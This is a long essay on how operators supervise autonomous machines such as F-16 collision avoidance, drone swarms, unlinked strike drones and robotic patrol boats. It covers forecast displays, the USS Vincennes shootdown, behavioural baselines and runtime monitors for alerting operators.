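A fighter pilot in a steep dive close to the ground may be about to crash or may be flying as intended, and the two look the same from outside until the last seconds. By the time a crash forecast is trustworthy, a human no longer has time to respond. A warning early enough for a slow human response would go off constantly in normal low-level flight, and pilots would learn to ignore it.

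The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16s in 2014, acts without waiting for the pilot. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the recovery path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

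Its developers gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions comes last, the system waits until almost the last possible moment to intervene, and does not intervene at all when doing so would be dangerous. The developers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it switched on.

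According to published tallies from the early 2020s, the system had saved about a dozen F-16s, and the number is probably higher now. Some of the pilots had lost consciousness under high acceleration, so no warning could have helped them. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but that judgement is fairly safe when the recordings show that the pilot was unconscious.

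This success does not carry over to every decision that people are too slow to make. Pulling up is nearly always harmless, even when unnecessary, while firing a missile by mistake can kill someone. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief defends Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system act within fractions of a second. That is plausible where only attacking drones are likely to be in the air. But where friendly aircraft may also be there, automatic interception is no longer safe by default, and lack of time is a weaker reason to allow it.

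### Swarms that need time to settle

Intervening quickly can make things worse with a swarm, a large group of robots that each adjust to their neighbours, even though the time sum favours a quick response. A new order may arrive while the robots are partway through carrying out the last one and pointing in different directions. If the operator waits, the robots may settle into an arrangement that makes the new order easier to carry out.

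Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect benevolence in human control of swarms in the presence of latency*. Their participants directed a simulated swarm in a foraging task over a delayed link, and successful operators took advantage of the waiting time in different ways. A display that predicted the swarm's movement reduced the harm from the delay.

The total time is the wait before the order plus the time the swarm needs afterwards. Waiting longer reduces the total as long as each extra second of waiting saves the swarm more than one second. For example, if an immediate order would take 100 seconds to complete and an order given after 20 seconds would take 60, waiting would finish the task 20 seconds sooner. These figures are illustrative, and in other cases the best wait is zero.

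People can learn when to give a swarm a new command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, asked participants to redirect a simulated swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the mathematical optimum. Participants came close to the optimum with practice, and they did better with displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement. For the patrol boats, this suggests forecasting the shape of the group, since a separate line for each of the eight boats would leave the operator to work out whether the group was settling.

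However, waiting uses up lead time. If the eight boats took, for illustration, 90 seconds to settle, the total would rise from 110 seconds to 200, past the forecast's 190-second limit. The operator cannot wait that long when one of the boats is closing on a ferry. The console needs to let the operator take a single boat out of the group and to forecast what the other seven will do without it.

### Weapons without a link

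If no order can reach the machine, the last moment for intervention is the launch, and the forecast has to cover the whole mission.

The best-documented recent case is a Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead and killed three people.

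Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, and Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*, a Greek summary of the reporting, adds that about five other drones flew with this one and that none emitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because a drone without antennas could simply follow a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The main evidence that the software chose the target is the code on the onboard computer, which Ukrainian officials say revealed the types of target the drone had learned to attack. Times reporters saw debris from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but the reading of the code comes from one side in the war.

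A Ukrainian test may have come earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist article, ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years ago with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The story depends on a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In a sense, that is a forecast for a whole mission, but it predicts only what will happen to anyone in the area, not who will be there.

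Such weapons still seem to be rare. In April 2026, The Decoder reported a CSIS finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield independently found, selected and engaged targets. The report came before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and a one-off test would not contradict the finding. More commonly, a person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack if the link drops. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment says that fielded systems still largely keep a human in control, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of a Business Insider article. His example is the Hornet, a strike drone that can lose its satellite link in a steep dive.

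A weapons specialist quoted in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, describes the same drone differently, saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them to targets as they find them. Both modes may exist, and they call for very different forecasts, because in one the operator knows the target and has to foresee only the last part of the flight, while in the other the target is unknown at launch.

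The drone's route may be easier to forecast than its surroundings. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried terrain images that helped it stay on course, so its position error need not have grown steadily as the patrol boat's does. But a drone flying at, say, 30 metres a second takes about 90 minutes to cover 100 miles, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover eight kilometres. A commander who checked the target area for civilians just before launch would know very little about who was there when the drone arrived.

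Shorter missions make the problem more manageable. In a Swedish demonstration, a drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the objects it found and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle, all in under 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026). A person on foot could cover at most about 480 metres in that time. People had set the mission's parameters and drawn the map the drone used, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). The demonstration showed that the drone could work without communication, but a pilot stood by as a safeguard.

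For a mission without a link, one predicted track is therefore little use. The operator needs to see the whole area the drone could reach, how long it could stay there, and every object in that area that its software might accept as a target. The forecast also has to cover failures on the way to the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone's planners apparently knew the place and the type of target, but people died when the drone hit a wall on the way. Better forecasts would not have protected everyone in that city, though. Local officials say that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and propane tanks. If so, the drone was searching for the kind of civilian object its operators intended it to hit.

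Restoring the link would not always restore control either. The Decoder reports that CSIS found automatic target recognition in Ukraine works at about one kilometre on average in combat. A drone flying at an illustrative 25 metres a second would therefore first recognise its target 40 seconds before reaching it. An operator with the patrol-boat operator's response times would still be working out what the drone had chosen.

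### What operators do with a forecast

A forecast that looks the right distance ahead still has to improve decisions. Much of the research on this starts from a model in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, US Army Research Laboratory, 2014). The model divides what a machine can show its operator into three levels: what the machine is doing and trying to achieve (Level 1), its reasoning (Level 2), and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is (Level 3).

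Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software offered them two plans and marked one as its first choice. Everyone completed eight missions with Level 1 information, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the software lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

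Participants made better choices and trusted the software more as the displays showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. However, the last increase in information added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The participants were also comparing plans before a mission, which is a different task from the one facing a person who has watched eight quiet boats for nine hours.

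Mercado and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found better performance but also higher workload and slower responses. Other experiments have found problems with trust. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested changes of route. Explaining the suggestions made participants less likely to accept bad ones. When the researchers added details that were hard to interpret, complacency returned and performance fell. Those details concerned the software's information rather than forecasts, but a poorly explained uncertainty band around a forecast could have the same effect.

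In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues in Australia asked participants to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission using an imperfect decision aid. One group saw more of the basis for the aid's advice than the other. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money, and the researchers varied how much was at stake in each decision.

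The group with the more transparent aid checked less often and made important decisions faster, but no more accurately. Loft and colleagues treated the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if accuracy does not suffer. It is more worrying in a military system, because an enemy may cause the aid to make errors it has never made before, and an operator who has stopped checking is unlikely to find them.

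None of these experiments varied the forecast horizon, so they don't directly support the figures of 110 or 190 seconds. They do support showing uncertainty in a form operators can act on. On the patrol-boat console, the projected track could widen as it extends and stop at 190 seconds, because a longer projection would start to mislead the operator. A mark at 110 seconds would show the operator that a normal response would be too slow for any problem forecast to occur sooner.

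Operators also need to know what will happen if they give an order. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, and the US Army responded by keeping launchers on standby. ARI recounts, from work by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, how a second friendly aircraft was lost anyway. A tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them, which automatically started an engagement. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. An on-screen warning that "ready" would cause the battery to fire might have helped, whereas a forecast of where every aircraft was going would not have.

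### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. It describes five seconds as a lower bound and says that operators also need training, a good display and a command culture that encourages them to question the machine.

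One of its two main sources for these figures suggests a longer window. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Errors in position stopped falling after about 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Operators might need longer still, because the participants were watching the screen from the start and did not have to decide whether to use lethal force. A forecast display might shorten the time by showing where everything is going, but that would have to be tested.

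Five seconds is very short compared with the time sum. The patrol-boat operator needs 60 seconds to diagnose and decide, and the link delay alone would use up the whole window. Five seconds could be enough if the operator had been following the target for some time and only had to confirm or object. The law would therefore need to define when the clock starts and stops. A sensible definition would start it when the operator can see the target and the reason for the engagement, and stop it at the last moment an order could still reach the weapon.

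A minimum time for each engagement also doesn't limit how many engagements an operator has to handle. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, although people still validate the targets. At five seconds each, one person could approve them all in under 17 hours. At 60 seconds each, the work would take 200 hours and at least five people. If several engagements came up together, an operator nominally given five seconds for each could have only about one second for each.

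The exemptions matter even more, because the proposal would probably exempt a Patriot battery defending against missiles as a time-critical system. ARI uses the Patriot accidents to show why operators need time, but it also says that the difference between manual and automatic control becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, a range that includes five seconds. Operators would have no window after launching a weapon without a link, so such a weapon would need a waiver.

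There is still a case for the rule, because five extra seconds would make very little difference in most attacks and would have lengthened the Swedish demonstration by less than 2 per cent. The rule would also make developers justify leaving a person out. But designers might treat the minimum as a target and build consoles that allow only five seconds. Congress could reduce that risk by also requiring each developer to measure how long trained operators take with the actual system, and to show that its forecast extends further ahead than that.

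## Historical context for judging present behaviour

A forecast shows the operator where a boat is going, but some decisions depend on what the boat did before. Suppose boat five has made 21 course corrections in the past hour. Even though the figure is accurate, the operator can't tell whether to worry without knowing how many corrections the boat usually makes.

The same difficulty arises when a reading rises slowly and the operator has to decide whether it is a trend or a passing fluctuation, or when the operator looks back at the screen after a two-minute phone call and several things have changed. It also arises when a movement is odd for one boat, place or season but routine for another, which is why McDermott and colleagues have interviewers ask about a satellite's typical movements.

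### Climbing or descending: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed the roughly 290 people on board. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the ship's crew began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

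The ship's Aegis combat system had measured the altitude correctly. Four large screens showed the senior officers each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not display altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number in a text read-out on an operator's console, and only for the aircraft the operator had selected. The read-out showed only the current value, so to see a climb, someone had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the new one.

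Several operators later remembered numbers that differ from those on the ship's tapes:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude an operator remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The recorded altitudes show the aircraft climbing, but the altitudes people remembered were falling. One air controller, who described his knowledge of the aircraft as a series of looks, remembered 9,000 feet on the third look, at 30 miles, and 7,700 feet on the fourth, at 15 miles. Both numbers were wrong, and together they were enough to make the aircraft appear to be descending.

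Some of these memories may have formed after the event. Investigators traced one operator's figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. They could not explain the reports made before the launch. Navy medical experts thought that the operator who made most of them had convinced himself the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit. The investigators also thought he might have called out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and his listeners might have mistaken it for altitude.

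*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, offers a different explanation. The ship's computer first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate was using. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the US Navy jet that now had that number. The investigation's timeline partly supports this. It records an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the tapes put it at about 380.

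If the operator had selected the right aircraft, a plot of its altitude over the previous minute would have made the climb hard to mistake, since it was gaining roughly 800 feet every 30 seconds. The plot would have shown a real descent by a different aircraft if he had selected the wrong one. A history display therefore has to keep following an object when its identifying number changes, and mark the change. On the patrol-boat console, that means tying each record to a particular hull.

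The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. The general in charge of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, and that the captain's air-warfare adviser could have seen the climb at once by looking at his own console. That criticism seems too harsh, because a single look shows the altitude but not whether it is rising or falling, and the tapes did not preserve what the adviser had selected. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the decision, given the other signs of danger and the time left, but he still wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The investigating admiral recommended an option to display altitude there.

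### The Navy's track-history display

After the shootdown, the US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the prototype the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people who decide whether to fire.

One part of the prototype plotted the selected aircraft's speed, altitude, course and range, along with the area from which the aircraft could release its weapons and the area the ship's weapons could reach. The designers' reasoning applies closely to the Vincennes incident. With earlier systems, officers had to remember old values and compare them with new ones, and short-term memory gets worse under stress. The plot let an officer see a change without having to remember earlier values.

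Another part compared eight of the aircraft's characteristics, such as the type of radar it was using, with the values typical of a threat and of a non-threat, and marked each as a fit, a misfit or unknown. Officers could read the value behind a mark by moving the cursor over it. The designers kept the raw data available because officers who tried earlier versions had asked to see it before deciding to engage. This is a good rule for any history display, since an operator who can't see the value behind a "misfit" mark can't tell whether the mark is wrong.

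Hutchins and colleagues say that the prototype significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers, but they describe the trial in a companion paper. The prototype had six parts, including the track history, reminders of required actions, and a list of evidence for and against each assessment. The reported improvement is for the whole prototype, so it does not show how much the track history contributed. Most errors in the programme's earlier experiments were failures to act, so officers may have done better simply because the software reminded them to act.

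### Replay or a list of changes

Operators who look away miss any changes that happen in the meantime, and the screen may show few traces of those changes when the operators return. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, found that replaying the missed period at high speed hardly helped.

The 35 participants, recruited from the public, local universities and the researchers' own company, watched a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft. In each of three 15-minute sessions, they had to report about 36 significant changes. About half were aircraft crossing a range ring on the way in, which is easy to spot afterwards because the aircraft is just inside the ring. Others, such as a sudden loss of altitude, left less trace. Five times in each session the screen went blank without warning, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two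 minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

Each participant was in one of five groups. The first group had only the current picture. The second could replay events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, and the third had the same replay with red markers on aircraft as they changed. The fourth had markers on the live map but no replay. The fifth had a table, called CHEX, that automatically logged the time of each change, the aircraft and what had happened. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

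Participants with the log reported changes 57 per cent faster than those with no aid, missed none, and made fewer errors than any other group. When St. John and colleagues separated the ring crossings from the harder changes, plain replay was slower than every other condition, including no aid. After an interruption, participants using replay reported only half of the changes and took an average of 32 seconds to report one, compared with 10 seconds for those with the log. Markers on the live map prevented most misses but led to the most errors, because participants could see that an aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

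Replay takes time, and the viewer still has to spot the change. A two-minute gap takes six seconds to replay, but the tool always ran up to the present, so starting the same replay five minutes later would take 21 seconds. Participants did not seem to notice that replay was not helping them. They used plain replay more than 30 times a session, as often in the last session as in the first, and if asked, they would probably have said they wanted it.

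However, the test favoured the log. Participants only had to report changes, and the log in effect listed the answers, apparently with no false entries. Each group had only about seven people, few of them likely to have experience of air defence, and one of the researchers had developed the log. The most important later evidence comes from an air-warfare simulation in which participants also had to assess aircraft and defend their ship. Other researchers added the same kind of log to it and found that the log made participants worse at detecting changes and increased their workload. It helped only when participants had no other tasks.

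An operator with eight boats is sometimes busy with other tasks, so the log seems best suited to the first half-minute after an interruption or a change of watch, when the operator needs to catch up. It should be short, list only changes that could alter a decision, and not distract the operator afterwards. Replay may still be useful when the order of events matters, for example to see how two boats came to be circling each other, but St. John and colleagues did not test this use.

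### Building a baseline

An operator needs a baseline, or record of normal behaviour, to tell whether 21 course corrections in an hour is unusual, because neither a plot nor a log shows what is normal. The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative.

Engineers must first define what to count. A "course correction" might be any heading change of more than two degrees that the boat makes to hold its planned track, excluding turns at waypoints or to avoid traffic. They then collect the hourly counts and calculate the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical hour falls from the mean. To judge a new hour, they subtract the mean from its count and divide by the standard deviation.

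In calm water, the boat makes an average of 12 corrections an hour, with a standard deviation of 3. A count of 21 is (21 − 12) / 3, or three standard deviations above the mean, and is worth checking. In rough water, waves push the boat about and it corrects more often, so the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. The same count is then only a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean.

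If the engineers pooled equal numbers of hours of calm and rough weather, the mean would be 16. The standard deviation would be 5.3, because it would include the difference between the two as well as the variation within each.

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | 21 corrections | 8 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 12 | 3 | 3.0 high | 1.3 low |
| Rough water | 20 | 4 | 0.25 high | 3.0 low |
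| Both pooled | 16 | 5.3 | 0.9 high | 1.5 low |

Neither 21 course corrections in calm water nor 8 in rough water looks unusual against a baseline that pools all weather conditions. Yet the 21 might mean a sticking rudder, and the 8 could be worse, because a boat that hardly corrects in heavy seas may have stopped sensing that it is off course. Operators tend to watch for too much activity, and a baseline should make too little activity just as visible.

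Load, speed, place, season and type of mission may all change what is normal, as sea state does, but keeping a separate baseline for each combination would leave too little data for each. Four sea states, three loads, five areas and four seasons make 240 combinations. Eight boats patrolling ten hours a day produce 2,400 boat-hours in a month, an average of ten per combination. Because a month covers only one season, most combinations would have no record at all. Engineers should split the record only where the split changes the numbers enough to alter a judgement, and pool the rest.

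Operators can also easily check a boat against the others. If all eight are making about 21 corrections an hour, the cause is probably the sea. If boat five is making 21 and the other seven are making 12, boat five has a problem. This comparison controls for weather and season without anyone having to record them, though it fails when a fault affects the whole fleet.

Operators can judge a count from a comparison such as "higher than 98 of the last 100 calm hours", without seeing standard deviations. The comparison is easier to understand and does not assume that the counts follow a bell curve. Software can run formal tests for departures from a baseline, and choosing those tests is part of designing an alert.

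### How baselines mislead

With too little data, the baseline is unreliable. After five calm hours, the estimated standard deviation could easily be 2 or 4 when the true value is 3. The count of 21 would then appear to be 4.5 or 2.25 standard deviations high, instead of 3. After 50 hours, the estimate is usually within about 10 per cent of the true value, provided the hours are independent. Ten hours from one night are not independent, because they share the same weather and load. The display should therefore show how many hours and separate patrols each comparison is based on. If a combination has only a handful of hours or patrols, the message "no reliable baseline" is more useful than a number.

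A fault that goes unnoticed for long enough becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the steering gear stuck during 20 of the 100 calm hours on record, and the boat averaged 21 corrections an hour during those 20. The mean rises from 12 to 13.8 and the standard deviation from 3 to 4.7. The next time the gear sticks, 21 corrections will be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3. Engineers should check the record against maintenance logs and remove hours with confirmed faults. They should not remove hours that merely look odd, because that would make the baseline too narrow and healthy boats would start to look faulty.

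Missions also change. If a commander moves the boats from patrolling a line to escorting ships, they will turn more often and hold unusual speeds, and comparisons with the patrol record will consistently make normal behaviour look abnormal. The operator will soon learn to ignore the display. The console should record which mission each baseline came from and withhold the comparison when the current mission differs.

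A software update can also make a baseline misleading, though less visibly. New steering software might hold a straighter course by making 18 small corrections an hour where the old version made 12 larger ones. Under the old baseline, every boat would look two standard deviations high on the day of the update. The problem is harder to notice when an update reduces the number of corrections. If the new software normally makes 9 an hour, a boat with a sticking rudder might make 13 and look normal against the old baseline. Engineers should start a new baseline for each version that affects the measure and keep the old one for comparison. They can begin collecting data for the new baseline while retesting the update.

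An adversary can exploit a baseline that updates itself. Suppose foreign fishing boats crowd boat five every night, and each time its collision-avoidance software gives way, moving its patrol line 10 metres closer to shore. The line's position normally varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The console compares each night with the average of the previous 30, and because that average moves too, the boat never appears more than about 155 metres out of place. That is 1.6 standard deviations and unlikely to worry anyone. After 60 nights the line has moved 600 metres, leaving that strip of water to the fishing boats.

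Egypt used a similar method on people in 1973. Its army held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the build-up before the October attack for another exercise.

Keeping a second baseline that does not update helps operators detect an enemy's attempt to change a system's behaviour gradually. A patrol line that shifts slightly each night, for example, could be six standard deviations from the first month's record by the sixtieth night. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated as seasons change and equipment wears. If the two baselines differ, someone should find out why before accepting the newer one as normal. A slow compass error would produce the same difference, so the check is useful even where nobody expects an enemy.

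### How much history to show

The right amount depends on the question the operator is asking, and showing everything would bury the answer.

An operator who needs to know whether a behaviour is usual is best served by a summary that gives the present value, the normal range for these conditions, and the number of hours of data that range is based on. The record can cover months, but it should not include data from before a software update or change of mission that altered the measure. The operator needs only one line on the console, with the individual hours a click away.

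A trend line suits a quantity that may be rising or falling, and the time it covers should match the speed of the change. A minute was enough for the airliner's climb, but the compass error, which grows by a tenth of a degree a day, needs weeks. Suppose maintainers check the compass daily and each check has a random error of about one degree. If they compared only the first and latest readings, they would need about 28 days to separate the drift from the noise with reasonable confidence. Fitting a line through all the daily readings would cut that to about 17 days. If the trend line covered just two days, the operator would see only noise and might react to it.

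After an interruption, the operator needs a change log that goes back to the last time they were watching. The console can start the log automatically when the operator takes a call or hands over the watch. The log should also list changes that have since reversed, because a boat that left its route and returned looks normal now but may leave it again.

Comparable past cases are most useful when a situation is too rare or too complicated to summarise in a number. The operator who asked whether a boat was turning wider than usual in a northerly wind could look at two or three earlier turns in the same wind, drawn to the same scale, with a note of what happened next. The software should choose those cases by how closely the conditions match. If it shows only memorable cases, such as turns that ended in a collision, every wide turn will look like the start of another collision. If 14 earlier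 turns were about this wide and 12 ended without incident, the operator should see that count before opening the record of either of the other two.

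## Choosing what an automated alert should watch

A history display helps only while the operator is looking at it, and an operator supervising eight boats is not looking at any given boat for most of the watch. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks a system's behaviour while it operates, can check all eight and alert the operator. A designer can base the alert on almost anything a boat reports, but choosing the condition is hard because each kind catches some of the ways a boat goes off course and misses others.

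### One alert, written out

An alert's specification needs five entries. This one completes the boundary requirement from the invented interview, and its figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Boundary alert |
|---|---|
| Assumption watched | A boat left to itself turns before it reaches the boundary. |
| Signal and update rate | Position, course and speed from the boat's satellite-navigation receiver, once a second. |
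| Rule for violation | In three reports in a row, the present course and speed would take the boat across within 180 seconds. |
| Response and deadline | The operator sends a new course, which has to leave the console at least 40 seconds before the projected crossing. |
| Authority | The operator may turn the boat or dismiss the alert as false. Only the officer in charge of the watch may let a boat cross. If no order or dismissal has arrived 35 seconds before the crossing, the boat turns away by itself. |

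The operator has about 138 seconds between the alert and the deadline, and needs 75 of them to notice, diagnose and decide. If a second boat sets off the alert at the same moment, it has to wait another 60 seconds, for a total of 135 seconds, which is still just within the limit.

It is better to start with the assumption than with the rule, although designers are often tempted to start with the rule because the data is already available. Starting with the assumption helps them see when an alert has stopped making sense. If a commander later orders the boats to escort ships across the boundary, the assumption no longer holds and someone has to change the alert.

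The rule also has to cover missing data. If a boat's reports stop, the console cannot calculate a crossing time, and the operator would see no alert, just as when nothing is wrong. The rule could count five seconds without a report as a violation.

A more serious weakness is that the boat supplies its own position. If an adversary broadcasts false navigation signals, the software will apply the rule correctly to the wrong position.

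### Fixed limits and predicted motion

The simplest condition is a limit on one value, such as fuel below 30 per cent or an engine above 95 degrees. Operators understand it at once, testers can check it in minutes, and it catches a large, sudden fault at the next reading. But it misses any fault that stays inside the limit, and it doesn't distinguish a rising value from a falling one. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, describes two recorded runs from software services in which repeated attempts made up 16.67 per cent of all attempts, against a limit of 50 per cent. The share was falling in one run and rising in the other. Likewise, an engine at 90 degrees may be cooling down or about to overheat. The boundary alert avoids this problem because its limit is on the time before a crossing.

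Software can also compare what a boat does with what its commands should have made it do. It takes the latest rudder and throttle commands, uses a model of the boat to calculate where it should be a few seconds later, and subtracts that position from the measured one. Engineers call the difference a residual. If a 30-degree turn normally takes 12 seconds and boat three takes 20, the residual grows during the turn, even though the boat's speed, heading and position all stay within their limits.

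This comparison catches sticking steering gear or a fouled propeller. It misses a dead camera on a boat that still steers well, and it misses swapped digits in a waypoint because the boat carries out the wrong order correctly. The residual also depends on the model. If the model leaves out a current of one metre a second, a healthy boat will have a residual of 60 metres after a minute.

### Rules about behaviour over time

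Some faults show only in the order of events or the time between them. Engineers can write rules about these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. For example:

G (d < 500 → F[0,20] v < 3)

Here d is the boat's distance from the ferry in metres and v is its speed in metres a second. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if so, then", and F[0,20] means "at some moment in the next 20 seconds". The rule requires a boat that comes within 500 metres of the ferry to slow below 3 metres a second within 20 seconds. Software can check the rule and calculate the margin by which a boat met or broke it. A boat whose lowest speed in those 20 seconds was 2 metres a second met the rule by 1 metre a second, and one whose lowest speed was 4 broke it by the same margin.

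A rule of this kind can catch two boats circling each other, for example by forbidding three full turns in ten minutes without an order. It misses any behavior that nobody wrote a rule for. A rule with a grace period also cannot trigger an alert until the period ends, so the 20 seconds near the ferry reduce the operator's lead time.

*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) notes that checking elaborate rules can take more computing power than a small onboard computer has, and that many methods need some access to the internals of the system they check. A navy that buys its boats from a contractor may not get that access.

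### Monitoring a closed box

Nenchev and Sotiriadis, of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, designed a monitor for surveillance missions that needs only the robot's position and a measure of how well the robot has been covering each area. It does not need access to the internal workings of the autonomy software.

One method divides the space into areas and gives each an uncertainty score, which shrinks while the robot observes the area and grows while it does not. The mission fails if any score passes its limit. In the worked example, the limit is 4 and the score of an unobserved area grows by up to 15 per cent a second. At that rate, a score of 2 passes the limit in five seconds, during which the robot can move about 3 metres at its top speed of about 0.6 metres a second. If the robot is more than 3 metres from the nearest place where it can observe the area, it can no longer prevent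 the failure, even though every score is still within its limit.

Before the mission, a computer works out a safe set, which contains the combinations of position and score from which the mission can still go well. During the mission, the monitor only checks whether the current combination is in the set. A single set covering all the areas soon becomes impractical to compute. For two areas, it took 3,319 seconds, while separate sets for the same areas took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Nenchev and Sotiriadis offer a proof that the separate sets together give the same answer as the combined one, provided that the areas' scores do not affect each other, which would not hold if fog hid three stretches of coast at once.

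Nenchev and Sotiriadis tested the monitor on a 5-kilogram wheeled robot in an indoor labyrinth with ten areas. The patrol failed because the robot loitered in one part and neglected two areas. The monitor gave an alert before the scores reached the limit, correctly identified the neglected areas and produced no false alarms. Each check took about 0.3 milliseconds. Three trials of each configuration gave similar results.

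The only comparison was with a plain limit on the score, which by definition cannot give advance warning. The paper does not report the warning time in seconds, so it is unclear whether an operator could have used the warning. A patrol of several minutes also provides little evidence about false alarms over a ten-hour watch.

In the proof, "no false alarms" and "no misses" mean only that the separate sets agree with the combined set, not that they agree with real failures. The definition of the set is also a problem, because it requires the mission to stay safe whatever speed the robot chooses. Taken literally, this would rule out every useful state, since a robot that is free to stand still can neglect every other area. The sets in the test presumably use the weaker condition usual in control theory, that at least one safe choice remains.

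Even so, the idea suits the patrol boats. An alert based on it would warn an operator that a stretch of coast was about to go unwatched, a mission failure that limits on a boat's position would not reveal.

### Slow drift

A fault can be too small to show in any single reading. Suppose boat five's steering wears slightly, and its average in calm water rises from 12 course corrections an hour to 13.5. The calm-water baseline has a standard deviation of 3, so this is a lasting shift of half a standard deviation. An alert set at three standard deviations from the baseline mean fires only when an hourly count goes above 21 or below 3. According to a table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, such an alert takes 155 readings on average to catch a shift of this size. At one reading an hour, that is more than 15 ten-hour watches.

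The limit is slow because it judges each reading alone. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. The procedure is set out in a university lecture by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. First, express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the normal mean. Then subtract a small allowance k, called the reference value, and add the result to a running total, which goes back to zero whenever it would become negative:

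new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

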